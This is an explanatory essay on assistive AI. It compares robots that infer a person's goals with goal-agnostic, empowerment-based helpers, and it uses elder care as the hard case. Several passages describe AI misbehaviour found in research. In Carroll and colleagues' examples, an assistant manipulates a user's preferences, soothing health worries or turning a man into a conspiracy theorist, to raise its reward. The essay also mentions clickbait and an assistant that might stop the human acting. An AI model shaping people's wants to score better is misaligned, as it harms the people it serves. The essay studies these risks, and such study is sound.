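# Assistive AI that does not infer a person's goals, and why caregiving is the hard case

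## What would it mean to help someone without working out their goal?

Assistive AI covers robots and programs meant to benefit a particular person, such as a prosthetic limb that adjusts to its wearer, a coding assistant, or a machine that fetches and carries things in someone's home. Most of these systems first estimate what the person wants and then act on the estimate. A smaller body of research, most of it from 2020 or later, explores how to help without that estimate, usually by increasing the person's control over what happens next. Caregiving is hard for both approaches because a good caregiver looks after a person's lasting ability to run their own life. That work has no point of completion, and it may conflict with what the person asks for now.

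Suppose a woman in her eighties gets up from her armchair and starts walking towards the kitchen. She shares the flat with a robot that can roll, lift and carry. A laundry basket and a heavy box are in the hallway between her and the kitchen.

She might tell the robot to bring her a glass of water, and it does. This works well when she knows what she wants, can put it into words and bothers to say it. But much of the help in a household happens without anyone asking.

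The robot might also guess. If it is four o'clock and she made tea at four yesterday, it might fill the kettle before she does. In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, an essay on machine caregiving, Christian (2025) points out that children already help in this way at eighteen months, stepping in when they see an adult with full hands struggling to open a door. Some research prototypes do something similar. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) presents a helper for simulated homes that watches another agent at a household task, keeps revising its guess about what the task is, and looks for parts worth helping with while the guess is still uncertain. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes a household robot that serves one person at a desk. It uses one camera frame per second and a memory of the person's past activities to choose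 a single job, such as bringing the milk or putting away a bowl, or no job if none fits the moment.

The robot might instead just push the basket and the box against the wall. The woman can then get to the kettle, the bathroom or the front door, and the robot never has to find out which she wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) use almost the same case in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"). Heavy objects block a hallway, and a robot can either clear a path or carry the person through. Both get the person to the far end, but only clearing the path lets them walk there themselves. Du and colleagues allow that either may be the more appropriate help, depending on the context.

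A robot that only clears the hallway leaves the woman to make her own tea, whereas one that had correctly guessed she wanted tea would have had the water boiling by the time she arrived.

### The scene in technical terms

Work on assistants takes most of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, so the robot and the woman are both agents. A *state* is a description of the whole situation at one moment, including where the woman, the robot, the basket and the box are. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state, such as taking a step or lifting the basket. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Habits count as well as plans, so if the woman turns into the kitchen nine times out of ten when she leaves the living room, that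 is part of her policy. A *reward function* gives a numerical score to states or actions to represent what an agent wants. If the woman wants only tea, every state in which she holds a full cup might score 1 and every other state 0.

The *time horizon* is how far ahead consequences count. Du and colleagues fix it at a set number of steps. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) looks only one step ahead in its simplest measure. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) picks a future moment at random, with near moments more likely than distant ones. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly that likelihood falls. At 0.99, the average look-ahead is about a hundred steps.

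The time horizon can decide which help looks good. Over one second, moving the basket does nothing for the woman, because she has not reached it yet. Over a minute, it determines whether she gets to the kitchen. A robot that always fetches the tea could do well over a minute but badly over a year, when the important thing may be whether she still walks to the kitchen at all.

The human and the assistant act in the same world, so the next state depends on both their actions. If the woman takes action h and the robot takes action r in state s, the world moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, h, r). When she steps forward as the robot drags the box across her path, she ends up standing still, which neither action would have brought about alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) introduced an influential version of this two-agent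 setting, now called the assistance game, in which both agents receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function.

The woman's policy depends on what she wants. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a later paper on assistance games, defines the human's policy as a rule that takes in the state and the human's reward parameters, the numbers that specify what this human wants. If we write g for her goal, her policy is π(h | s, g), so a woman who wants tea and a woman who wants her post walk differently from the same spot.

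The two approaches to helping differ in the inputs to the robot's policy. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which belongs to the goal-inferring tradition, the robot sees the human's action h, updates a belief b about what the human wants, and acts on both of these and the state s, so its policy is π(r | s, b, h). Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study a robot whose policy is π(r | s). The human still has a goal that guides her actions, but the robot's policy does not take a belief about that goal as an input.

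*Goal inference* is estimating a person's goal or reward function from what they do or say. *Goal-agnostic assistance* is help chosen using an objective that contains no estimate of what this particular person wants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses the second term for a family of methods that includes its own, in which the assistant does not observe the goals of anyone around it.

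The definition covers only the assistant's objective, but a trained assistant can learn things its objective does not specify. Du and colleagues ran an experiment in which people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an artificial copilot. The copilot could not see the landing site, but it kept a memory of the player's last twenty inputs, and its training reward depended partly on landing at that site. It could therefore earn more reward by inferring the player's intention from the inputs, as Du and colleagues acknowledge of the earlier method they built on. They added a bonus for keeping the craft controllable, which did not depend on a goal, so the copilot's training combined a reward tied to the player's goal with one that was not.

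### What an assistant can leave out

Papers that propose help without goal inference differ in what they leave out. The smallest omission is the estimate of which goal the person has. The robot in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) neither knows nor forms beliefs about anyone's actual goals, but it has a large set of possible goals and, for each one, a model of how a person with that goal would behave. In the flat, it would work out how likely the woman is to reach the kettle if she wants the kettle, the bathroom if she wants the bathroom, and so on. It would then act to keep many of these within her reach, without estimating how likely she is to want any of them.

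That robot's design relies on a lot of general information about people. Heitzig and Potham expect designers to derive the set of possible goals from the information about human goals in language models, so they need no data on one individual's wishes. An earlier paper by the pair, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also includes assumptions about how rational people are, what they expect of one another and which social norms they follow. Heitzig and Potham do not have the robot infer the individual's actual goal because, they say, such goals change and observers cannot reliably identify them from behaviour.

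Other methods drop goals from the objective altogether, usually by maximising the person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions influence what happens next. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that empowerment makes no reference to goals, whereas the measure that Heitzig and Potham use depends centrally on them. Myers and colleagues say that the only structural assumption their method needs is that the human's actions exist. It need not treat those actions as attempts to get anything. A robot that maximises empowerment would move the basket because, with the basket gone, a step forward and a step sideways lead the woman to different places.

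The argument that this should help her still relies on goals. Myers and colleagues prove a result linking their objective to a person's expected reward, but the proof assumes that the person has a reward function and tends to choose actions that serve it. It also assumes that what people want is spread evenly over all possible states, so a woman would be as likely to want to stand in the broom cupboard as at the kettle. Nobody believes that human wants are distributed this way. The assumption makes the mathematics tractable and is not used in training, but the guarantee depends on it.

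Methods that don't infer a person's goals still need some knowledge of the person, and it is hard to see how any method could do without it. Du and colleagues illustrate their approach with a robot that operates four doors. One door is too small for the person to pass through, and another leads to a place that a third door already reaches, so opening either of them gives the person nowhere new to go. The robot has to know something about the person's size to leave the small door shut.

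The method of Franzmeyer and colleagues probably needs the least information about the agent it helps. Their assistant learns by observation alone to estimate how many different states another agent can reach, or how varied those states are. They contrast this with empowerment, which an assistant can compute for another agent only if it knows that agent's available actions and has a simulator of the environment. Myers and colleagues avoid the simulator, but their assistant must still observe the human's actions, which they list as a limitation. Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistant still has to learn about a particular agent, and they assume that this agent picks better actions more often than worse ones.

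An assistant built on a language model can know a great deal about what people usually do without estimating what a particular person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that does not try to infer what the programmer is building. A language model estimates how predictable the next stretch of a program is, and the assistant learns to write the predictable part and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. Information about what programmers usually do next comes from the human-written programs used to train the assistant and from the text the estimating model had already learned from. One might doubt that the assistant avoids guessing the goal, since code is often predictable because its purpose is obvious. Ellis and colleagues could reply that the assistant stops where the purpose is no longer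 obvious, which is where a wrong guess would do the most damage.

A goal-agnostic caregiver could use facts about how steady the woman is on her feet, how much she can lift and whether she left the stove on last week, because none of these is an estimate of her goal. It would not have to treat her as a stranger. A fair concern is that it could have detailed information about her body and habits and still have none about what she cares about.

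### Good help and good care

Researchers can partly test by experiment whether goal-agnostic help is good help. Franzmeyer and colleagues score their helper by the reward that the other agent collects, using a goal known to the experimenter but not to the helper. Du and colleagues used a similar standard in a small simulated world and found that guessing the goal works best when there are few possible goals and the assistant has the right list. When the list was long or wrong, increasing the person's control led to success more often, though somewhat more slowly. Heitzig and Potham go further, with the working hypothesis that a completely goal-agnostic approach is enough to make AI systems both safe and useful. Heitzig also co-wrote the paper with Ruiz-Serra, which disclaims any suggestion that one of the measures it compares is a safe objective by itself.

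Whether such help can also be good care is a separate question, but researchers linked the two early. Du and colleagues named elder care as a possible use of their method in 2020. In 2024, Myers and colleagues introduced theirs by comparing the assistant to a parent. They wrote that a good parent empowers a child to make decisions that matter and to flourish, rather than prescribing the best outcome for the child. The comparison is attractive because parents can help without having a specific goal in mind. Teaching a child to read helps with many later goals that neither the parents nor the child could list. Parents may also have a definite goal and still be poor parents, for example if they settle on a medical career for a four-year-old and arrange everything around it.

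But the comparison with a parent assumes a good deal that the method does not supply. Parents know their children intimately, and Christian notes that caring for a child often means denying a request or physically stepping in. He argues against goal inference that a machine that adopts a person's goals as its own captures one part of care but misses others, including help that nobody asked for. His point also bears on a machine that has no view about the person's goals. And a child normally grows out of needing the parent, while a woman in her eighties may need more help each year. Myers and colleagues use the parent example only as motivation. They tested their method with simulated humans, on a grid of movable blocks and in a cooking video game.

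Suppose the robot clears the hallway, and the woman reaches the kitchen and makes her tea. By the standard of the experiments the robot helped, but it could still have cared for her badly. Perhaps she should not be lifting a full kettle with that wrist, or perhaps she could have moved the basket herself but will soon be unable to because the robot always does it for her. An experimenter can mark the kettle as the goal and count how often she reaches it, but can't do the same for running her own life, because that isn't a location.

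## Why does helping usually require knowing what someone wants?

Moving the basket helps the woman wherever she is going, but most help is useful only for some goals. Suppose she gets up either to make tea or to take her medicine, which she keeps in the bathroom. The robot could roll ahead of her and fetch the kettle. This saves her a walk if she wants tea, but if she wants her medicine, the robot blocks the hallway to the bathroom and she has to stand and wait for it.

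Suppose a robot can fetch the kettle for a woman or stay put. Fetching the kettle is worth +1 if she wants tea and −1 if she wants her medicine, and staying put is worth 0 either way. Before she moves, tea and medicine are equally likely. The expected value of fetching the kettle is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as staying put, so the robot has no reason to go.

Then she takes a step to the left. From earlier days the robot has learned that she steps left with probability 0.8 when she wants tea and 0.3 when she wants her medicine. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability on new evidence, multiplies each goal's starting probability by the probability of the step under that goal, and divides by the total:

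P(tea | left) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

Fetching the kettle is now worth 0.727 − 0.273, or about 0.45, so the robot should fetch it. A second step to the left would raise the probability of tea to 0.88 and the value of fetching the kettle to 0.75. If her first step had been to the right, the probability of tea would have dropped to 0.22 and the value of fetching the kettle to −0.56.

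The robot's best action also depends on how bad a wrong guess would be. If the penalty for making her wait for her medicine is 5 instead of 1, fetching the kettle after one step to the left has an expected value of about −0.64. The robot should then stay where it is, even though she is still more likely to want tea.

The basic argument for inferring goals is that an act can be good under one goal and bad under another, so an assistant with no view about the goal has no basis for choosing. The argument doesn't apply to acts that help under every likely goal, but these tend to be the general, early parts of a job. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from building houses in the video game Minecraft. A helper can dig the foundations while knowing very little about the house, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

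### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The robot in the example had a record of how the woman walks when she wants tea and when she wants her medicine. An assistant seldom has such a record, so it needs a general theory of how people's wants lead to their actions. The main family of methods for inferring wants from actions is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which goes back to work by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in the late 1990s. It infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that collects a given reward.

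Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a reward function, which describes what someone wants, usually captures a task more briefly and robustly than a policy, which describes what they do. If someone moves the kettle to another shelf, a robot that had memorised the woman's movements would reach for the old shelf, but one that had worked out she wanted tea could look for the kettle.

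The simplest theory is that people do whatever serves their goals best. Since they plainly don't, much of the work on goal inference uses the *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann* model, named after a formula of the same shape in physics. If h is the woman's action, s the state and g her goal, the model gives her policy as

π(h | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, h, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, h′, g)),

where the sum runs over every action h′ open to her. Q(s, h, g) is the total reward she can expect under goal g if she takes action h now and acts well afterwards. The number β stands for how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she almost always does what is best for her goal. In between, she makes mistakes, and makes costly ones less often than cheap ones.

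The robot's confidence depends heavily on β. Suppose the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 came from this model, with left and right as the only options. If the robot assumed the woman was twice as reliable, those probabilities would become 0.94 and 0.16, and after the same step to the left it would put the probability of tea at 0.86. If it assumed she was half as reliable, it would put the probability of tea at 0.63. The robot can't work out which value of β is right from one step.

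The model is so convenient that even *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* relies on it for its proof about the person's reward.

### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in the plan of learning someone's reward function by watching them and then acting on it. First, a robot that learns that people want coffee in the morning and adopts that goal would try to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for them. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is acting alone, which leaves no room for teaching. Making coffee the quickest way is a poor demonstration because it doesn't show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

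Their assistance game deals with both flaws. The human and the robot share a reward, but only the human knows its parameters, θ. The robot's aim is always to maximise the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns about θ. Because the human also gains when the robot learns, she can get more reward by acting less efficiently to show the robot what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example about office supplies. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if she made two paperclips, a robot that started with no information about her preference would infer that she clearly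 prefers them. It would make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which loses 0.04 at first but leads the robot to make 50 of each.

A robot that doesn't expect to be taught can be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a human and a robot taking turns to build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already in place. The human's shape needs a block at the side next, while the other possible shape can take its next block either at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the human acts as though she were alone, and starts out 70 percent sure that she wants the other shape. She puts a block at the side. That was the only sensible move for her real goal and one of two for the other, so the probability of her real goal rises from 0.30 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.46. Because this is still below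 one half, the robot adds the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side and completed the same wrong shape.

The difficulty remains no matter how rational the robot assumes she is. The paper proposes a robot that interprets her moves as deliberate hints. The paper proves that this removes the robot's uncertainty in a single step for a class of games in which each goal can have a distinct action that signals it. Critics worry that such robots go wrong when the human isn't trying to teach. The paper replies that they respond more readily to whatever the human does, which gives her more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of her is inaccurate.

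Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. But experiments before 2025 rarely went beyond small grids with about ten possible goals.

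AssistanceZero's assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified Minecraft world of 11 × 10 × 10 cells without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players earn a point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either one gets a block wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to keep still and built essentially nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that an assistant with this reward might stop the human from acting so that it could take the actions itself.

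Their own algorithm uses a neural network to predict which type of block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the AlphaZero program that plays Go and chess, then uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27 percent of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. In a separate comparison, an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3 percent of the house, while the one trained on the assistance game built 26 percent.

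Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people, who each built one house five times, first for practice, then once alone and once with each of three helpers. On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1, the imitation-trained one at 1.7 and an expert human at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the rest.

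That is good evidence that a very long list of goals is no longer an obstacle in itself. It is weaker evidence about an assistant for a home, because the players had the plan on their screens throughout, the plan never changed, and all 10^400 goals were arrangements of blocks.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play the same game repeatedly and have to work out what each human action should mean. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption about the limits of computation is false. However, the guarantee covers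 a pair of algorithms, one for the assistant and one for the human, and a person going about daily life is unlikely to follow the human's algorithm.

### When the real goal is not on the list

Suppose the woman wants neither tea nor medicine. She has heard a car and is going to look out of the kitchen window, which is to the left of the kettle. The robot has only tea and medicine on its list of goals. She steps left three times, and the probability it gives to tea rises from 0.73 to 0.88 to 0.95. The two probabilities still add up to one, because Bayes' rule divides by the total over the goals on the list, so nothing in the result shows that a goal is missing. The robot calculates that fetching the kettle is worth about 0.90, and rolls into her path.

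Du and colleagues ran a small experiment on this. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with heavy blocks on all four sides, and a robot that could move the blocks tried to infer where the person was going. It considered two possible destinations. When the real one was among them, the person got there in all 100 trials, but when it wasn't, the success rate fell to 55 percent. When the person was in a corner behind two blocks, the success rate fell only from 100 to 92 percent. In the failed trials, the robot had put a block on top of the real destination. The person then walked up to the block and waited. Waiting gave the robot no new evidence, so nothing changed until the trial timed out after 1,000 steps.

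A longer list of possible goals doesn't necessarily solve this. When Du and colleagues listed every square on the grid, the person in the middle still succeeded only half the time, because the robot was too unsure of the destination to keep it clear. AssistanceZero suggests that better prediction can overcome this kind of uncertainty, but prediction can't help with a goal the designers had no way to represent, such as a player's wish to build the house alone.

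Another reply is to reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose the robot starts with 0.2 for something else and 0.4 each for tea and medicine, and assumes that she steps left half the time when she wants something else. After one step to the left, the probabilities are 0.59 for tea, 0.22 for medicine and 0.19 for something else. If the kettle would also be in her way when she wants something else, fetching it is worth 0.19 instead of 0.45. This makes the robot more cautious, as it should be. But the 0.2 and the one half are made up, because a robot can't look up how people walk when they want something nobody has thought of.

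A robot can also hold back when a person's behaviour fits no goal in its model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* says, citing earlier work, that a robot typically would, but leaves such behaviour out of its own analysis. Holding back would help if the woman started climbing onto the table, but not when she walks to the window, because that looks just like a trip to the kettle.

### Wanting something and failing to do it

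Suppose the list of tea and medicine is right, but the woman leaves her tablets on the shelf five evenings in a row. The robot initially assigns a 90 percent probability to her wanting to take them. It assumes that she would skip them on 20 percent of evenings if she wanted them and on 80 percent if she didn't. Each skipped evening is therefore four times as likely if she doesn't want them, and after five the probability that she does has fallen below 1 percent. If she does want them but keeps forgetting, the robot has reached the wrong conclusion with near certainty.

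The Boltzmann model is especially prone to confusing mistakes with preferences. It assumes that mistakes are random and independent of each other, so a mistake someone repeats every evening looks like a preference. But people's mistakes are often systematic. They forget the same things, put off the same chores and overvalue what they can have today.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem does not come only from choosing a poor model. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's rationality, biases and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both parts from it. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is easy to prove, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the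 observed policy. The tablets on the shelf are compatible with the person wanting them and forgetting, not wanting them and acting sensibly, or wanting nothing at all.

Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless or can be reduced. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and watching someone in more situations can rule out many explanations of their behaviour. More data doesn't remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because they already assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The observer also has no safe option, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

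The main result of the paper is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many fit, doesn't work here. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as that the woman values nothing and just behaves this way, or that whatever she does at each moment is exactly what she most wants to do. The sensible explanation, in which she has real wants and recognisable human failings, requires a longer program. An explanation in which she wants the opposite of everything and plans perversely requires a program of about the same length as the sensible one. Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one.

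They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that it can't get from behaviour alone. They don't think this makes inference hopeless. People often agree when they judge someone to be forgetful or weak-willed, which suggests that they share such assumptions. For example, a daughter who sees the tablets on the shelf doesn't conclude that her mother has stopped caring about her blood pressure.

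Defenders of goal inference can accept all this and try to model the errors, and AssistanceZero shows that doing so helps. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different models of the human player. Two of these models were designed to maximize reward, one of them in a roughly Boltzmann-rational way, and they finished nearly every house within ten minutes, when real players had completed only 80 percent. The assistants trained with these two models did worst across the simulated partners. The best assistants trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players.

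*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer what someone wants while they are still learning how to get it. Earlier work allowed for people's mistakes but assumed that their way of acting stays fixed. A woman in her first week with a walking frame may go the long way round the sofa because she hasn't yet found out that the frame fits through the gap. By the second week she will take the shorter route, even though she wants the same things as before.

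These successes don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, as the Minecraft study shows. Laidlaw and colleagues could tell a player's mistakes from the player's wishes because they had given each player a plan and assumed that the player wanted to build it. That normative assumption is very reasonable in a game. But at home, nobody gives the robot a plan of what the woman wants, so a designer has to decide in advance which of her habits count as failings.

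### Preferences that change, or that the assistant changes

The 2016 assistance game assumes that the human's reward parameters are static. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, a woman called Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. An assistant could infer both preferences perfectly and still not know which to act on.

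The problem gets worse if the assistant can affect what Alice wants. Suppose the designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health may achieve this more easily than nagging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content about it, so the assistant did an excellent job by her final preferences, even though her earlier self would have been appalled.

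Carroll and colleagues model this formally, with a reward function that can change from step to step, partly because of what the AI system does. In one case, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates this at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. If the system counts three steps and scores each by what Bob thinks at the time, it gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than it gets by leaving him alone. A longer horizon increases the total further. In other cases a short horizon is the problem, as with clickbait, which earns reward immediately but loses trust later.

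Designers could score the system by different preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options and find a serious weakness in each.

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Pays the system to make the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so persuasion pays even more |
| The person's at the start | Locks those preferences in, and may leave the later person miserable |
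| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and some unwanted influence remains |
| The person's at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| The person's right now, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait, and makes for a less capable helper |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
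| All that the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as no system | Often permits only inaction |

The third option, scoring everything by a person's original preferences, can leave that person unhappy. It looks the safest because it seems to give the system no reason to tamper with those preferences. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. An assistant that scores outcomes by that ambition encourages him to pursue it. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him to write.

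This is mainly an objection to the idea that inferring goals is enough, rather than to inferring them at all. An assistant that knew exactly what a person wanted at every moment would still have to decide which of those wants to serve. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

The problem remains under the newer guarantees. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human's preferences change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the first round. They prove that if later preferences can depend on earlier events in the game, there are fundamental limits on how well any assistant can learn. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a robot that gives the woman a taste for tea at four by bringing it at that time every day.

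### Asking instead of guessing

The most common defence of goal inference is that a robot which knows it is unsure can ask. After the woman's first step to the left, fetching the kettle is worth 0.45. If the robot asks and she answers truthfully, it will fetch the kettle in the 73 percent of cases where she wants tea and stay put in the others, which is worth 0.73. The question adds 0.27, so the robot should ask if the bother to her is less than that. After a second step to the left, the question adds only 0.12. But in the version where delaying her medicine carries a penalty of 5, the robot would stay put without asking, so asking after the first step adds the full 0.73. If the robot were certain she wanted tea, rightly or wrongly, it would have no reason to ask, which is why defenders think it so important that the robot remain uncertain.

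*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to assistants built on language models. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model write several guesses about what the user means and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates possible answers to a question, estimates how much better it could act on each, and subtracts a penalty for the burden of asking and answering. It asks only if the result is better than acting at once. Asking whatever reduces uncertainty most would be simpler, but can produce questions whose answers make no difference to the task. For example, if the woman is on her way to the bathroom, the robot doesn't need to find out which mug she prefers, even if it is very unsure.

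On a test of household planning for users with particular preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences. An assistant specially trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percent better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often went ahead without asking, as a sensible person would. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to use more reasoning, so more computation alone didn't produce this judgement about when to ask.

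Asking also partly fixes an incomplete list. REVOIR's guesses are sentences, not entries in a fixed table, so if the woman says she heard a car, the next guesses can include the window. Asking helps less with forgetfulness and changing preferences. If she says she wants her tablets and then leaves them on the shelf, the robot must decide whether to go by her words or her behaviour, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

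The experiments make asking look easier than it is, because a language model played the user in all of them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds some realism by training an assistant with both patient and impatient simulated users. But the experimenters set each simulated user's goal in advance, while a real person sometimes gets up from an armchair without having decided on anything. If a robot then asks someone, "Would you like some tea?", they may well say yes, and it would be hard to tell whether they already wanted tea or got the idea from the question.

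## How does caregiving differ from helping with a task?

Even a robot that always knew what the woman wanted could take poor care of her. She might, for example, attempt fewer tasks each month because she needed new glasses and nobody had noticed.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik defines care by two features that set it apart from other relationships. *The cognitive science of caregiving* (Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025), the outline of a conference symposium, describes care as asymmetric and altruistic. It is asymmetric because the carer has resources that the cared-for person lacks, such as strength, money or know-how. It is altruistic because the carer gives those resources because the other person lacks them, without expecting a return.

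Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* that a friend who never takes a turn at cooking will eventually wear out the friendship, while a parent may cook for a child for decades and expect no meals back. Dominance is also asymmetric, but there the weaker person serves the stronger one's goals. Paid care isn't necessarily a trade, since someone other than the person receiving it usually pays. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, describes a home nurse who shopped for particular patients and set rat traps in their rooms, although health insurance covered neither.

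A robot could, in theory, have both features fairly easily. It can lift a box that the woman can't, and its only reward in the assistance game is hers. The purpose of the carer's resources is harder to specify, and Gopnik distinguishes three aims. Carers may aim at the person's objective good, as when a parent feeds a baby. They may aim at what the person thinks is best, even if they themselves disagree. Or they may give the person the means to pursue their own ends, whatever those turn out to be.

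### A father who won't move

The *Introduction* to *The Social Science of Caregiving* (2025), a collection of essays from a project that involved Gopnik's lab, mentions a parent determined to stay in a house that may no longer be safe. Suppose the parent is an eighty-four-year-old man who lives alone and has fallen twice on his steep stairs. His daughter thinks he should move to a ground-floor flat, but he refuses.

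If she aims at what is objectively good for him, she will try to get him out of the house. She might argue with him every Sunday, or enlist his doctor. If she aims at what he wants, she will help him stay, carry his laundry upstairs and keep her doubts to herself. If she aims to give him the means to pursue his own ends, she might put in a second banister, find him a class to strengthen his legs, and take him to see two flats so that he knows what he is turning down.

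The banister serves all three aims, as most help in an ordinary week probably does. The aims conflict when the banister isn't enough. Even giving him the means to run his own life can then go against his wishes. If he breaks a hip next winter, he may never live on his own again. A daughter who cared only about how much control he would have over the next five years might therefore push for the flat now, just like a daughter who cared only about his safety.

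Thomas and colleagues, a group that includes Gopnik, classify such cases a little differently. They regard carers who help an elderly parent towards a goal the carers think unwise as serving the parent's autonomy, which the group calls a "meta goal". On Gopnik's list of aims, the same help would seem to come under what the parent wants. Both classifications are reasonable, because autonomy covers more than one ability.

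### Deciding, carrying out, and having ends of one's own

The father can decide where to live, but he has more trouble carrying out the decision because living there means using the stairs. Another sense of autonomy is the ability to develop goals of one's own. For example, he might take up the accordion, or discover at eighty-four that he likes company after all.

A person can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. A robot that carries him upstairs whenever he asks lets him decide when to go but does the climbing for him. Another man, who has dementia, may be able to leave the house but unable to judge whether to go out in January without a coat. Christian discusses an example of the remaining case from Ray Bradbury's 1950 story "The Veldt", in which an automated house does everything for a family. The father has removed the machine that paints pictures because he wants his son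 to learn to paint, but the boy says he doesn't want to do anything except look, listen and smell. He can decide what he wants and the house will provide it, but he has hardly any ends that would require him to do something himself.

Gopnik thinks that helping people form goals is a normal part of care. A carpenter can sell customers what they already want, but a teacher's or therapist's job includes helping someone form desires that may be very different from the helper's own. Parents have to do this from the beginning, with a child who can't yet make decisions. An assistant that must infer a goal before it can help would have little to infer in such cases.

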